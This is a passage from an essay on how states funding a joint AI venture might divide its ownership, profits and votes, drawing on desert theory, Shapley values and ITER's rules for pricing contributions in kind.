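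Baumann (2014), in *Defending the One Percent?*, finds a further gap in Mankiw's later essay on the richest Americans. Even someone who could measure contributions would need a rule for turning them into rewards. Baumann allows that this would be easy if contributions had a value in money, because the reward could equal that value, but he doubts that they do. Under that rule, a state that paid $10 billion would get $10 billion back. The contribution key instead gives a state that supplied 10% of the inputs 10% of the result, however large the result is, and contribution alone gives no reason to prefer this rule.

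### What the money could have bought

A funder could instead base its claim on how much of its national income it gave up. Suppose a large state with a GDP of $20 trillion pays $200 billion, or 1% of its annual income, while a small state with a GDP of $50 billion pays $2.5 billion, or 5%. The contribution key would give the large state 80 times the small state's share, even though it gave up only a fifth as much relative to its income.

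Bruenig (2015), in *Wages of Abstinence and Risk*, makes the same point about private investors. Rich and poor savers get the same return on each dollar, though the poor give up far more to save it.

A defender of the key can answer that $200 billion would have built 80 times as many hospitals as $2.5 billion, so the large state did sacrifice 80 times as much. The hospital count is correct, but it leaves out how much people needed the hospitals. Another approach is to multiply the share of income each citizen gives up by the number of citizens. If the large state has 300 million people who each give up 1% of their income, and the small state has 10 million who each give up 5%, the large state's total is six times the small state's.

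| Measure of sacrifice | Large state : small state | Resulting shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 80 : 1 | 98.8% and 1.2% |
| Percentage of national income | 1 : 5 | 16.7% and 83.3% |
| Percentage of income, added up over citizens | 6 : 1 | 85.7% and 14.3% |

Only the measure in dollars agrees with the contribution key, and it reveals least about how much anyone went without.

The other measures give strange results if they determine ownership. Hardly anyone would accept that the small state should own 83% of a venture for which it supplied about 1% of the money. In *Giving Capitalists Their Due*, a defence of profit, the philosopher Kershnar (2005) gives a similar reason for rejecting sacrifice as a basis for pay. If two builders do the same job for the same client, the less able one does not deserve more money just because the work took him more effort.

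Sacrifice makes more sense as the basis of a debt than of ownership, much as Feinberg treated pay as compensation for burdens. A joint venture might repay its poorest members first, with interest, before anyone else received a dividend. That would recognise their burden without giving them most of the equity.

### Risk, judgement and arriving early

Kershnar is not persuaded that people deserve a reward for taking a risk, although risk looks like a better match for ownership because owners can lose their money if a project fails. He argues that people who play the lottery, or who invest in gold mines where there is little sign of gold, take large risks and seem to deserve little for it. When a risk does seem to merit a reward, he thinks the reason is the benefit it brought to others.

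Bruenig objects that people who take the same risk do not get the same reward. Two investors might put equal amounts into equally risky assets, and one might gain $1,000 while the other loses $100. If taking the risk deserved a reward, both would deserve the same reward, and more than a friend who kept the same amount under a mattress. Yet the friend ends up better off than the investor who lost money.

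This problem arises between rival ventures but not within a single venture, where members that pay the same amount at the same time succeed or fail together. If two alliances each spent $100 billion and only one succeeded, their members would have taken much the same risk, but those in the failed alliance would get nothing. So risk may help to explain how the winners should divide their fortune, but not why they deserve one.

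Members that pay at different times also run different risks. Suppose one state pays $10 billion when the venture has a 20% chance of success, and another pays $10 billion two years later, after promising results have raised the chance to 80%. If failure means losing everything, the early state must get back $50 billion from a success to break even on average, and the late state only $12.5 billion. Compensating them for risk would therefore mean dividing their joint holding 80 to 20, whereas the contribution key, which counts only dollars, would divide it equally.

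Companies often deal with this by charging later investors more for each share. A joint venture could do the same, but its members would have to agree on the odds of success at each stage, and those that joined early would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk they took.

An early funder may also have noticed something that others missed. In "Why Profits Are Deserved" (1987), N. Scott Arnold argued that opportunities for profit arise when people are using resources badly. In his view, an entrepreneur who notices this and moves the resources to a better use serves the purpose of the market and deserves the profit, while one who guesses wrong deserves the loss. In Kershnar's summary of the argument, this system encourages efficiency, gives resources to people who have used them well, and shows competitors what works.

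If most governments were spending too little on computing power and one saw this before the others, Arnold's argument would support rewarding that government, but not in proportion to what it paid. A state whose early $1 billion showed that the project could work may have exercised better judgement than one that added $50 billion once everybody knew. Most of a large company's profit goes to stockholders who spotted no opportunity, and a government that buys 2% of a successful AI venture would be in much the same position.

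Kershnar himself objects that Arnold justifies profits by their good effects, not by anything the entrepreneurs have done. Christman, in *Entrepreneurs, Profits, and Deserving Market Shares*, objects to the size of the reward, which depends on how much customers want the product and how close rivals are to matching it. The entrepreneur controls neither, so two people could show the same skill and make very different profits. Christman concludes that entrepreneurs deserve neither their profits nor their losses, though they may be entitled to them.

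Kershnar replies that luck of this kind affects every desert claim. A baseball player is worth more to his team if his substitute is poor, but the player still produces the value. This reply works for ordinary competition. It works less well for an AI venture whose members had banned outside training runs, because they would have removed the alternatives themselves, as if the player's club had persuaded the league to suspend his substitute.

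Even Kershnar claims only that profits track contributions in general. He allows that where the parties split the gain within a single transaction is arbitrary. A joint AI venture is one transaction between a handful of governments, so his defence of profit gives no reason to think that those governments deserve any particular percentage.

In *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?*, Mulligan (2018) shows why a contribution may not be enough either. Two chief executives have to decide how much oil their firms should buy. One consults experts and orders the right amount, while the other spends all his firm's cash on oil for no reason. A freak earthquake then drives up the price, which ruins the careful executive's firm and makes the reckless one's prosper. Mulligan doubts that the reckless executive deserves his salary, even though his purchase saved the company. Likewise, a government that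 backed an AI venture only to please a local chip maker, and happened to be right, could claim that it contributed but could hardly claim good judgment.

### One payment, three contracts

Suppose a state pays $10 billion of a venture's $100 billion cost, and the other members invest the rest. The state could lend the money and get back $15 billion in total. It could accept a capped return of 10% of the venture's value, up to a limit of $30 billion. Or it could become a residual owner and take 10% of what remains, without limit. The amounts below include the original $10 billion.

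| Final value of the venture | Loan | Capped return | Residual ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $200 billion, twice its cost | $15 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| $10 trillion, 100 times its cost | $15 billion | $30 billion | $1 trillion |

If the venture doubles its money, the cap makes no difference. If it returns 100 times its cost, ownership pays 33 times as much as the capped return, although in either case the state paid the same amount on the same day, gave up the same things and showed the same judgement. If every member had accepted the cap, they would receive $300 billion in total, leaving $9.7 trillion for other purposes.

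A defender of ownership will answer that residual owners should have the gain because only they bear the loss. This argument is weaker in a total failure, because the lender also gets nothing unless the member governments have guaranteed the loan. In a partial failure, owners do bear more of the loss. If the venture ended up worth $50 billion, the lender would still collect $15 billion, and the owners, who had put in $90 billion, would share the other $35 billion. They would lose about 61% of their money while the lender made a profit.

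So owners have a good claim to more than lenders get, and the odds suggest how much more. If p is the chance of success, and failure means losing everything, an investor breaks even on average when a success pays back k times the investment, where:

k = 1/p

If the venture has a one-in-three chance of success, investors would need a return of three times their payment to offset the risk, which is the cap in the table. At one in ten, they would need ten times. Risk alone would justify a return of 100 times only if the chance of success were 1%, and few finance ministries would spend $10 billion at those odds. Investors would also want compensation for the wait, and perhaps for their aversion to risk, which would raise these multiples somewhat. But for any realistic odds, the required return is still finite. The members would have to agree on it before they paid, because everyone will find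 the risk easy to play down once the venture has succeeded.

Mulligan's theory suggests where to put the cap. He thinks people deserve income for their contributions but not economic rent, which is any payment beyond what it takes to bring a resource into use. If someone values an hour of leisure at €100 and has no other offers, they will work that hour for €101, so nearly €900 of an hourly wage of €1,000 would be rent.

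Some payments that look like rent are necessary, however. A drug company might not develop a medicine without the hope of a monopoly profit. Mulligan does not count necessary payments as undeserved, though he is unsure whether drug patents really are an example. On his view, a state that would have funded the venture for a promise of $30 billion or less does not deserve the other $970 billion that ownership would bring. Intelsat's regulated return on capital came close to this model.

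Someone has to receive the surplus above a cap, and funders may feel that they have a better claim to it than countries that did nothing. Perhaps they do, but even if their claim is the strongest, they would still have to show that contributing $10 billion earns them $1 trillion.

### How much power a vote buys

A state with a tenth of the equity gets a tenth of the profit, but a tenth of the votes may give it no power. Under the Forethought plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and a simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those questions alone. A holder that raised its share from 2% to 20% by buying from other minority holders would receive ten times the dividend but still couldn't change the result of any of those votes.

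A state can gain voting power even as its share falls. Before B's second payment, A held 60% of the venture, B 30% and C 10%, so A could decide everything by simple majority. Afterwards A and B held 46.2% each and C held 7.7%, so any two of them could form a majority, and C's vote mattered as much as A's.

Under a two-thirds rule, the same payment would have had the opposite effect on C. Before the payment, A would have needed either B or C to pass a motion, so C would have been as useful an ally as B, which had paid three times as much. Afterward, passing a motion would have required both A and B, and C's vote would have made no difference.

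Forethought would require two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including which company builds the models and the models' values and release. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the eight other founders 15% between them, for a total of 67%, just over two-thirds. The United States could therefore block any major decision alone, but would need other members' votes to pass one.

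This assumes that all the equity carries votes, but some of it would not. Companies and individuals would have no votes, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, not for countries only in good standing. The American position then depends on which votes count towards the total. Except in the last row, the table assumes that companies and individuals buy all the equity on sale.

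| Who votes | American share of the votes | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 67.5% | None |
| Holders of all the equity | 52% | 14.7 percentage points |

The United States could end up with two-thirds of the votes by itself. But a major decision would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, each counted once however much it had paid. With nine founders that means six, so the United States would need five partners to agree. Most of the partners' power over major decisions would therefore come from their status as founders rather than from their funding.

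### Protecting a stake and protecting everyone else

The best argument for giving votes to funders is that they need control to protect their investment. A lender can write its terms into a contract, but an owner's return depends on thousands of later decisions that no contract could list. For example, a voting majority might hire companies from its own countries at inflated prices, sell computing time cheaply at home, or issue new shares that shrink everyone else's holding.

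These dangers are real but are a poor argument for votes in proportion to payment. A state with 52% can already protect itself. Small holders are the ones at risk, and proportional voting leaves them with no defence against the majority. Independent audits, a veto over new shares and a right to sell out at a fair price would protect them better. The argument also applies only to decisions that affect the investment, and has little bearing on what values a model should have.

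A funder also cannot claim votes because it deserves the profit. On Kershnar's account, capitalists deserve their profits because they own the assets and decide what to produce, when and how much. Their control is part of the reason they deserve the profit, so a state that claimed control because it deserved the profit would be arguing in a circle.

A rival view, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. People everywhere would live with the venture's models and share the danger if the developers lost control of one. A farmer in Bangladesh who put in nothing could lose her livelihood or, in the worst case, her life, while a state that puts in $10 billion risks only that money as an investor.

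Taken literally, the principle gives too many people a vote. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a woman's choice among four suitors deeply affects all of them, but does not entitle them to vote on whom she marries. The farmer differs from the suitors because she could lose things she already has, while they lose only something that was never theirs. This gives her a stronger claim to stop the venture from endangering her than to help run it, so her government has a stronger claim to vote on the release of a dangerous model than on who builds the data centres.

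Funders and outsiders mostly have claims over different decisions, but some decisions affect both. A year of extra testing before a release might cost the funders billions while making everyone else safer. Here the funders' claim seems weaker, because the venture could pay them for the delay, but no payment could make up for a catastrophe.

### Selling profit without control

Companies can sell a share of the profit without an equal share of the votes. The simplest way is to issue non-voting shares, which carry only a right to dividends. Forethought proposes selling such shares to companies and individuals, partly to keep the project legitimate. The venture could also offer them to states. A sovereign wealth fund that mainly wanted a return could then invest $20 billion without giving its government influence over what the models may do.

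Under a vote cap, votes rise with payment until they reach a ceiling. If a venture capped the United States at 40 of every 100 votes and cancelled its other 12, only 88 would remain, and the American share would be 45.5%. Intelsat avoided this by giving the excess to the other governors. If the eight other founders received the 12 votes, their combined share would rise from 15% to 27%. In both versions the United States would need allies for an ordinary majority, and it might refuse to join on those terms.

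A cap does nothing for countries without equity. To give them a voice, the venture would have to allocate some votes by membership or population, or let outsiders veto a short list of dangerous decisions.

States that give up votes will probably want something in exchange. Suppose a government would pay $10 billion for 10% of the equity with votes, but insists on 12% for the same money without them. The extra 2% is what it thinks its votes are worth, and the venture can pay for that out of profit.

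## Dividing credit when every input is needed

Cash contributions are easy to compare, because a dollar from one state adds as much as a dollar from another. The comparison is harder when one state sends chips, another builds data centres and a third lends researchers. According to the desert argument, states deserve ownership for what they added to the result, so its defenders have to show that, even then, how much each state spent reflects how much it added.

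### Chips that nobody can plug in

Training a large model takes chips, buildings, electricity, money and skilled people at the same time. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI will train new models, will cost well over $40 billion and draw up to 1.2 gigawatts, according to Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Its chips would be useless without the electricity. Microsoft has already had this problem. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, says in TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* that he has chips in stock but too few "warm shells", meaning empty data centres ready for hardware. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, blames delays at data centres on slow permits and shortages of equipment and workers.

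One input can partly make up for another. A laboratory that is short of chips can have its researchers design experiments more carefully. If researchers could fully replace chips, each input would have a product of its own, and the members could add the products up.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily AI companies can swap researchers and computing for each other. It uses estimates of research computing per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. In the simpler of its two models, a 1% rise in salaries relative to computing prices went with a 2.6% rise in computing per employee, so the companies could swap the two easily. The second model assumes that bigger AI models need bigger experiments, and its figure was about zero, which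 means that extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments. Both results rest on the same 27 observations and on a guess that research computing was always a third of training computing, so they leave the question open.

Later work also treats shortages as a threat to progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists labour, data and three uses of computing power as possible bottlenecks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI systems running on chips can take over some of the researchers' tasks, but the tasks still depend on one another. A joint venture could probably achieve something with an input missing, but much less than with all of them.

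### Contributions that add up to too much

Suppose State A supplies chips costing $60 billion, State B supplies data centres costing $30 billion and State C supplies researchers costing $10 billion. Together they produce models worth $300 billion. Without C's researchers, A and B could run older, published models and make $120 billion. Without B's data centres, A and C could install some of the chips in borrowed buildings and make $60 billion. B and C together would make nothing, as would any state alone.

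If one state withdrew, the venture would lose that state's marginal product:

- A's is 300 − 0 = $300 billion.
- B's is 300 − 60 = $240 billion.
- C's is 300 − 120 = $180 billion.

These figures add up to $720 billion, and the venture has only $300 billion to divide. The members could scale all three down proportionally, which would give A $125 billion, B $100 billion and C $75 billion. But then nobody would receive their marginal product, and the members would need some other reason for choosing those amounts.

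A total of 720 is acceptable as a description of causes. In *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, Behrle accepts that if production needs both of two inputs, each contributes the whole output. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Northcott, in which a bag of green fertiliser makes a plant grow 2 inches, a bag of blue makes it grow 4, and the two together make it grow 14. Green's marginal product is then 10 inches and blue's is 12, although the plant grew only 14. Two causes can each be responsible for most of an effect in this way, but two states cannot each own most of a venture because ownership shares cannot add up to more than the whole.

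### Euler's theorem and the last chip

Yet Clark's method, which pays each input its marginal product, divided the corn harvest exactly. According to HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, earlier economists had doubted that such payments would add up to the total product, and Clark offered only a loose verbal proof that they would. Philip Wicksteed gave a mathematical proof in 1894. Lee (2010) explains in *The product exhaustion theorem* that another economist, A. W. Flux, noticed the connection with Euler's work.

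Suppose that multiplying every input by some number t multiplies output by t to the power r. With the same symbols as for the corn harvest, Euler's theorem in its general form gives:

r × Y = (L × m_L) + (K × m_K)

The payments equal the output only when r is 1, as it was for the corn, which economists call constant returns to scale. If output is L × K, doubling both inputs quadruples it, so r is 2. With ten units of each input, output is 100, each unit has a marginal product of 10, and the payments come to 200. If r were ½ and output were still 100, the payments would come to 50 and leave half the output unassigned.

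Nobody knows r for an AI venture. Whitfill and Wu allow that doubling research effort may less than double the pace of progress, because some work is hard to divide among people working in parallel. But a developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing.

Even with constant returns, the three states' marginal products would add up to more than the total output. Euler's theorem applies to the last small unit of each input, such as one more chip or one more hour of research, but each state supplies all of an input. Suppose output is the square root of L × K, with 100 units of each, so that output is 100 and r is 1. The last unit of labour adds about half a unit of output, as does the last unit of capital, so labour and capital are each paid 50, which adds up to the output. But if one state supplies all the labour and another all the capital, output falls to zero when either leaves. Each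 state's marginal product is then 100, and the total is 200, twice the output.

Two early critics, Hobson and Adriance, objected that the last worker's product came from everyone's cooperation, so crediting it to individuals would count the same output twice. An essay in *Economic essays* treats Wicksteed's proof as a refutation. The proof does refute them for interchangeable farm workers, but their objection is still a good one for states that each control a whole input.

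### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around the double counting in the early 1950s. Imagine that the members join one at a time and that each gets credit for whatever it adds on arrival. The credit then depends on who came first, so Shapley averaged over every possible order. For the three states there are six (figures in billions of dollars):

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
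|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 120 | 180 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 240 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 120 | 0 | 180 |
| B, C, A | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 240 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **130** | **100** | **70** |

Each row adds up to 300, so the averages must too. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives a formula that produces the same result without listing the orders:

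φ_i = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here φ_i is member i's Shapley value, n is the number of members, v(S) is what a group S could produce, |S| is its size, and the sum covers every group that includes i. Each pair that includes A has a weight of 1/6 and the full group has a weight of 1/3, so A's value is 120/6 + 60/6 + 300/3 = 130.

The contribution key divides the same $300 billion quite differently:

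| State | Cost | Cost share | Profit under cost shares | Shapley value | Profit under Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 180 (60%) | 120 | 130 (43%) | 70 |
| B | 30 | 90 (30%) | 60 | 100 (33%) | 70 |
| C | 10 | 30 (10%) | 20 | 70 (23%) | 60 |

Under cost shares, every state gets back three times what it spent. Under Shapley values, A gets back slightly more than twice what it spent, while C gets back seven times. C's researchers cost little compared with what the venture would lose without them, and cost shares don't measure that loss.

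### Which of the axioms are moral

Shapley values have more to recommend them than a neat calculation. Shapley showed that only one rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. In one common version there are four:

- Efficiency: the members divide the whole output, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two members that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a member that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
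- Additivity: if the members run two projects, what each gets from both together is the sum of what it would get from each.

Symmetry is the moral claim that equals should be treated equally, and it counts members as equal if they have the same effect on output. Two states with the same effect would get the same share even if one had paid ten times as much. The null player axiom is also a moral claim, and it conflicts with the contribution key. A state might spend $20 billion on a data centre that the venture never uses and that would have added nothing to any group's output. The state would get nothing under this axiom, but a large share under the contribution key.

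Efficiency requires the members' shares to add up to the whole output. Like the contribution key, it assumes that the whole output belongs to the members, which countries outside the venture might dispute.

Additivity looks like a technical condition, since hardly anyone has moral views about adding projects together. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young 1982) showed that the Shapley value can be derived without it, using only efficiency, symmetry and the condition that a member's share must not fall if its marginal contribution to every group stays the same or rises. *Individual contribution and just compensation* (1988) uses a similar condition, the "marginality principle", under which a member's share depends only on its own contribution to output. It presents this as a way to extend the popular idea of reward for contribution to cooperation without a competitive market.

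This is awkward for defenders of the contribution key, because the desert argument already assumes something close to the marginality principle. Anyone who accepts that principle, and also wants to treat equals equally and divide everything among the members, must accept shares of 43%, 33% and 23% rather than 60%, 30% and 10%.

Other axioms, however, support different rules. *Fair Compensation* (Stovall, 2021) compares three ways for a firm to divide its output among workers: equal division, payment for individual contribution, and the Shapley value. All three are efficient and symmetric, and each is the only such rule with a certain further property. For the Shapley value, that property is that any two workers affect each other's pay equally. In the example, if C left, A and B would split their $120 billion equally and A would lose $70 billion. If A left, nobody could produce anything and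 C would also lose $70 billion. This could be seen as fair between partners, but it also means that each can threaten the other with an equal loss by leaving.

### What Sen denied

The economist Amartya Sen rejected using marginal products to decide what people deserve. In his 1982 essay "Just Deserts", quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), he argued that production usually combines different resources in a way that gives none of them a separate output. Marginal products help people decide where to put additional resources, but they don't show how much each resource produced. B's marginal product of $240 billion is a good reason to guard the data centres carefully, but it isn't evidence that they produced $240 billion of the models' value while the chips and researchers produced the other $60 billion.

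Like Joan Robinson, Sen refused to count owning productive resources as being productive. He also thought the argument left out the effect of prices. For example, an Indian barber may cut hair as well as a British one but earn much less.

Behrle answers part of this. If a workshop makes one fewer chair when a carpenter leaves, the missing chair may measure how important she was as a cause of the output, even though it doesn't follow that she built any particular chair. On this view, marginal products measure something real, but a further argument would have to show that people deserve to be paid for it.

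Behrle doubts that states deserve to own a joint AI project in proportion to what they pay. He imagines a hundred workers who build a magical house that multiplies any wheat inside it by a hundred. So many people help that the house would still have been built if any one of them had stayed away. Ninety-nine of the workers then bring one bushel each, and the last brings ten. Her marginal product is 1,000 bushels and everyone else's is 100, but they all did equal work on the house that made their marginal products so large. Behrle concludes that she deserves less than ten times what each of the others gets.

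The countries that agree not to train rival models are in a similar position to the builders. Suppose that the venture earns an extra $30 billion if at least two of three outside countries keep their promise, and all three do. Any one of them could break its promise without changing the result, so each has a marginal product of zero. Yet the money would disappear if they all broke it. The Shapley value works better here because it also counts what a country would add to smaller groups, where one more promise can be decisive. If the venture counts as a single party, it gets $15 billion and each country gets $5 billion, whereas the countries would still get nothing under the contribution key.

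P. T. Bauer, the development economist whom Sen was criticising, replied in The New York Review of Books that Sen had offered no criterion for judging cases of joint production. That complaint is fair, since a venture has to divide its income somehow, but it doesn't justify the contribution key. If nobody can say how much of the result each state produced, cost shares can't be justified as a measure of it and need some other justification.

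### A part that costs $1 billion

A Shapley rule is less attractive when one member controls something that all the others need. Suppose the example also includes State D, which makes a component that costs only $1 billion but that the chips need to work. The four states together still produce $300 billion, and no group can produce anything without both A and D. Averaging over the 24 possible orders gives A and D $90 billion each, B $70 billion and C $50 billion, so D gets 30% of the output after paying 1% of the costs.

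Now suppose State E learns to make the same component. D supplies what it did before, but its Shapley value falls from $90 billion to $21 billion. E also gets $21 billion, even if the venture never uses E's component. Lichtman (2024), in *Shapley Analysis*, criticises a similar result in an example with two sellers of right-hand gloves and one seller of a left-hand glove. A pair is worth $1. The left-hand seller gets two-thirds of a dollar and each right-hand seller gets a sixth, although only one of them can complete the pair. He points out that in a real market one right-hand seller would undercut the other, who would get nothing.

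Forethought makes the chip-supply countries founders because they have "hard power" over AI development. This describes D's position well, but a defender of D could say that its component is essential, and that D may be the only supplier because it spent decades learning to make such a difficult product. If so, the component's scarcity is partly D's achievement, and a rule based only on this year's $1 billion bill would miss most of D's contribution.

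That reply justifies giving D some credit, but it doesn't justify a share that falls by three-quarters because of something E did. D's skill and effort could be a basis for desert under Feinberg's test because they are facts about D, but D's lack of a rival is mostly a fact about other countries.

A marginal product does not distinguish between what would happen if D refused to cooperate today and what would have happened if D had never existed. If D refused, the venture would stop. If D had never existed, some other country might have developed the component years ago, and the venture might be only slightly worse off. The loss from a refusal measures D's power to make threats, while the loss if D had never existed is closer to what D has added to the world.

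The case for D is weaker still if a company in D makes the component and sells it at a profit. The chips' price already includes that payment, so D's government may have contributed only its decision not to block exports. In that case, a 30% share would reward it for that decision alone.

*Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an advance evaluation of a player's "prospects", which sounds more like an estimate of bargaining strength than a verdict on merit. But bargaining need not produce the Shapley value. *Worked examples of Shapley values* discusses an owner whose workers have no other jobs available, and who could therefore push their wages down almost to nothing. Similarly, with both D and E in the venture, A, B, C and D would receive $279 billion between them under the Shapley division, but could keep all $300 billion by leaving E out. So a state that demanded its Shapley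 value would need a moral argument for it, because it might get more or less through negotiation alone.

### Why a venture might count costs anyway

Cost shares have practical advantages that don't depend on desert. The members can observe what each one spends before anyone knows whether the models will work. Shapley values require estimates of what every smaller group would have produced, and with nine founding members there are 510 such groups, none of which ever exists. Even among three states, raising the estimate of what A and B would produce without C from $120 billion to $180 billion would cut C's Shapley value from $70 billion to $50 billion, and C would have difficulty proving that the higher estimate was wrong.

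Such disputes have already arisen at the US Copyright Royalty Board, which sets fees for uses of copyrighted work such as music streaming and relied on Shapley values in decisions published in 2019 and 2023. According to Lichtman, the economists who testified disagreed about whether to count copyright owners as one party or many, and the choice makes a large difference. In his example, a painter, a decorator, a furniture maker and an estate agent add $120 to the value of a flat. If all four are essential, each gets $30. If the painter is instead a team of three, all essential, each of the six people gets $20, so the painters get $60 between them for the same work.

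States could use the same trick. If two countries each lent half of C's researchers, and the venture needed both halves, they would get $50 billion each, or $100 billion together instead of $70 billion. If ownership were proportional to cost, they would divide C's 10% equally and gain nothing by splitting up.

A Shapley rule would also encourage members to become bottlenecks, for example by refusing to license a technology to their partners. Cost shares give no bonus for being hard to replace, although a scarce item's price may already include one. They also protect a member with high costs when the venture does badly. If every amount the three states could produce were a third as large, the venture would only break even. Cost shares would return everyone's money, but under Shapley values A would lose about $17 billion and C would make a profit of about $13 billion.

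In the best-known economic argument of this kind, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz suggested in 1972 that when a team's marginal products are too costly to discover, it may pay people roughly according to a measure of their input. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* distinguishes this practical difficulty from a deeper one. When inputs have a synergy, meaning they produce more together than separately, it is impossible in principle to pay everyone their marginal product. Cost shares in an AI venture are therefore a convention that members can have good reasons to adopt, rather than a rough estimate of some true division that better accountants could find.

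The convention has its own weakness, because it rewards spending. If A paid $120 billion for the same chips, its share would rise from 60% to 75% even though the models would be no better.

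## How international projects price contributions in kind

A venture could stop A from buying a larger share this way by crediting it with a set price for the chips, whatever A had spent. The venture would need set prices for everything its members supply other than money, including buildings, computing time and staff. International projects call such items contributions in kind and have priced them in very different ways.

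### Four prices for the same transformers

Suppose a state supplies the transformers that connect a new data centre to the electricity grid, and the other members have put in $900 million between them. The venture could credit the state with any of four amounts:

- The actual cost is what the state spent. A state-run factory made the transformers, rather inefficiently, for $80 million.
- The market price is what the state could have sold them for, which is $50 million.
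- The replacement cost is what the venture would pay for an equivalent set, including shipping and installation. A manufacturer would charge $70 million and take two years to deliver.
- The value to the project is what the venture would lose without them. The data centre would stand idle for those two years, and the loss, including the price of the new set, would come to $300 million.

| Standard | Credit | State's share of the venture |
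|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | $80 million | 8.2% |
| Market price | $50 million | 5.3% |
| Replacement cost | $70 million | 7.2% |
| Value to the project | $300 million | 25.0% |

For the same equipment delivered on the same day, the state's share is nearly five times as large under the most generous standard as under the least generous.

Each standard suits a different argument about desert. If the state deserves a share because of what it gave up, the market price is probably the best measure. Once the transformers exist, handing them over costs the state the $50 million it could have sold them for, and the factory had already wasted the other $30 million. If the state deserves a share because of what it added, the value to the project is a better measure. But when every input is needed, these values, like marginal products, add up to more than the project's total value. The replacement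 cost measures what the venture saved, which matters to a buyer but has little bearing on what the supplier deserves.

### ITER's unit of account

Seven members are building the ITER fusion reactor in the south of France: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. According to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025), Euratom is responsible for 45.46% of the construction and each of the others for 9.09%. The other six agreed to supply nine-tenths of their contributions in kind and a tenth in cash.

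Manufacturing costs vary from country to country, and exchange rates can change a lot while a reactor is being built. ITER's members therefore price their contributions in a shared unit, the ITER unit of account. One unit was worth $1,000 in January 1989. Each year the organisation uses an index of European consumer prices to update the unit's value in euros, which rose from €1,975 in 2023 to €2,082 in 2024.

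The members divided the machine into packages of components and agreed on a value for each. One of the smaller American packages consists mainly of instruments for measuring the plasma, the extremely hot gas in which fusion takes place. Its contract, Minihane's *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (2012), values it at 4,455 units, or about €9.3 million at the 2024 rate.

The United States earns this credit in stages. When it reaches a milestone, it sends ITER a request with evidence of the work. If ITER does not answer within 45 days, the request succeeds automatically. If ITER refuses, it must give reasons, and the United States then has 30 days to submit a recovery plan. The instruments go through several rounds of tests, some after delivery. The United States must also repair or replace anything defective for two years after ITER first accepts it, or until the reactor's first plasma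 if that comes sooner.

The United States gets a credit of 4,455 units for the instruments, whatever it pays its manufacturers. If the instruments cost €15 million, its taxpayers cover the difference, and if they cost €6 million, it keeps the saving. If it cannot deliver and the two sides cannot agree on a recovery plan, ITER may end the contract and obtain the instruments itself. The United States then pays their actual cost, plus the expense of handing over the work. A member that transfers part of its work to the central organisation also pays extra cash if the estimated cost is higher than the credit for that work.

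These rules give each member a strong reason to control its costs, but they only work if all the members accept the values used. The ITER Organization uses agreed values in its accounts "in the absence of a better means to assess the fair value" of the components. Many components are the first of their kind, so they have no market price. It also adjusts its credit figures every year to reflect refinements to the contracts and changes to the project.

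By the end of 2024, Japan had earned 19.8% of all the credit for contributions in kind to ITER and the United States 6.1%, although each is responsible for 9.09% of the construction. If shares had been based on deliveries up to that date, Japan's would have been more than three times the American share. Under ITER's rules, the difference doesn't change their shares, because the members agreed on those first and each must then deliver its part, much as Intelsat's members paid according to quotas.

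This also limits what an ITER member can gain from an inflated price. If a package is overvalued, the member supplying it can meet its obligation with less work but cannot raise its share. In a venture that sets shares by contribution, the same overvaluation would give the supplier more of the profit and perhaps more of the votes.

### What a member with 9% receives

ITER's members get votes, contracts for their own industries and access to the research, but they will not share a profit. When the experiments end, France will take over the reactor to dismantle it. Under the members' treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), votes reflect contributions when the members cannot reach a consensus. But the most important decisions, such as changing the overall budget or the division of costs,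 need unanimity, so a member contributing 9.09% has the same veto over them as Euratom.

A member's access to know-how does not depend on how much it contributes. Each member owns what it invents for ITER, but it must give every other member a free and irrevocable licence to use the invention in publicly funded fusion research. India contributes a fifth as much as Euratom and gets the same licence. The treaty's preamble states the principle that members share the scientific and technological benefits equally for research purposes and the other benefits "on an equitable basis".

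This works partly because know-how does not run out. If Korean engineers use a magnet design, Indian engineers can still use it. But when one country uses an hour of machine time, no other country can use that hour.

An AI venture would produce things of both kinds. Every member could use a copy of the same trained model, provided all of them could keep it secure, but computing time would remain scarce. The members could therefore divide the computing time by contribution and give everyone the model on equal terms. They would still have to decide who gets the income from selling access to outsiders, a decision ITER has never had to make.

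### EuroHPC and audited costs

EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, prices contributions in kind at actual cost. Its members are the EU itself, most European countries and associations that represent industry and researchers. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) created its present form and defined a contribution in kind, in effect, as:

contribution = eligible costs − public funding received towards those costs

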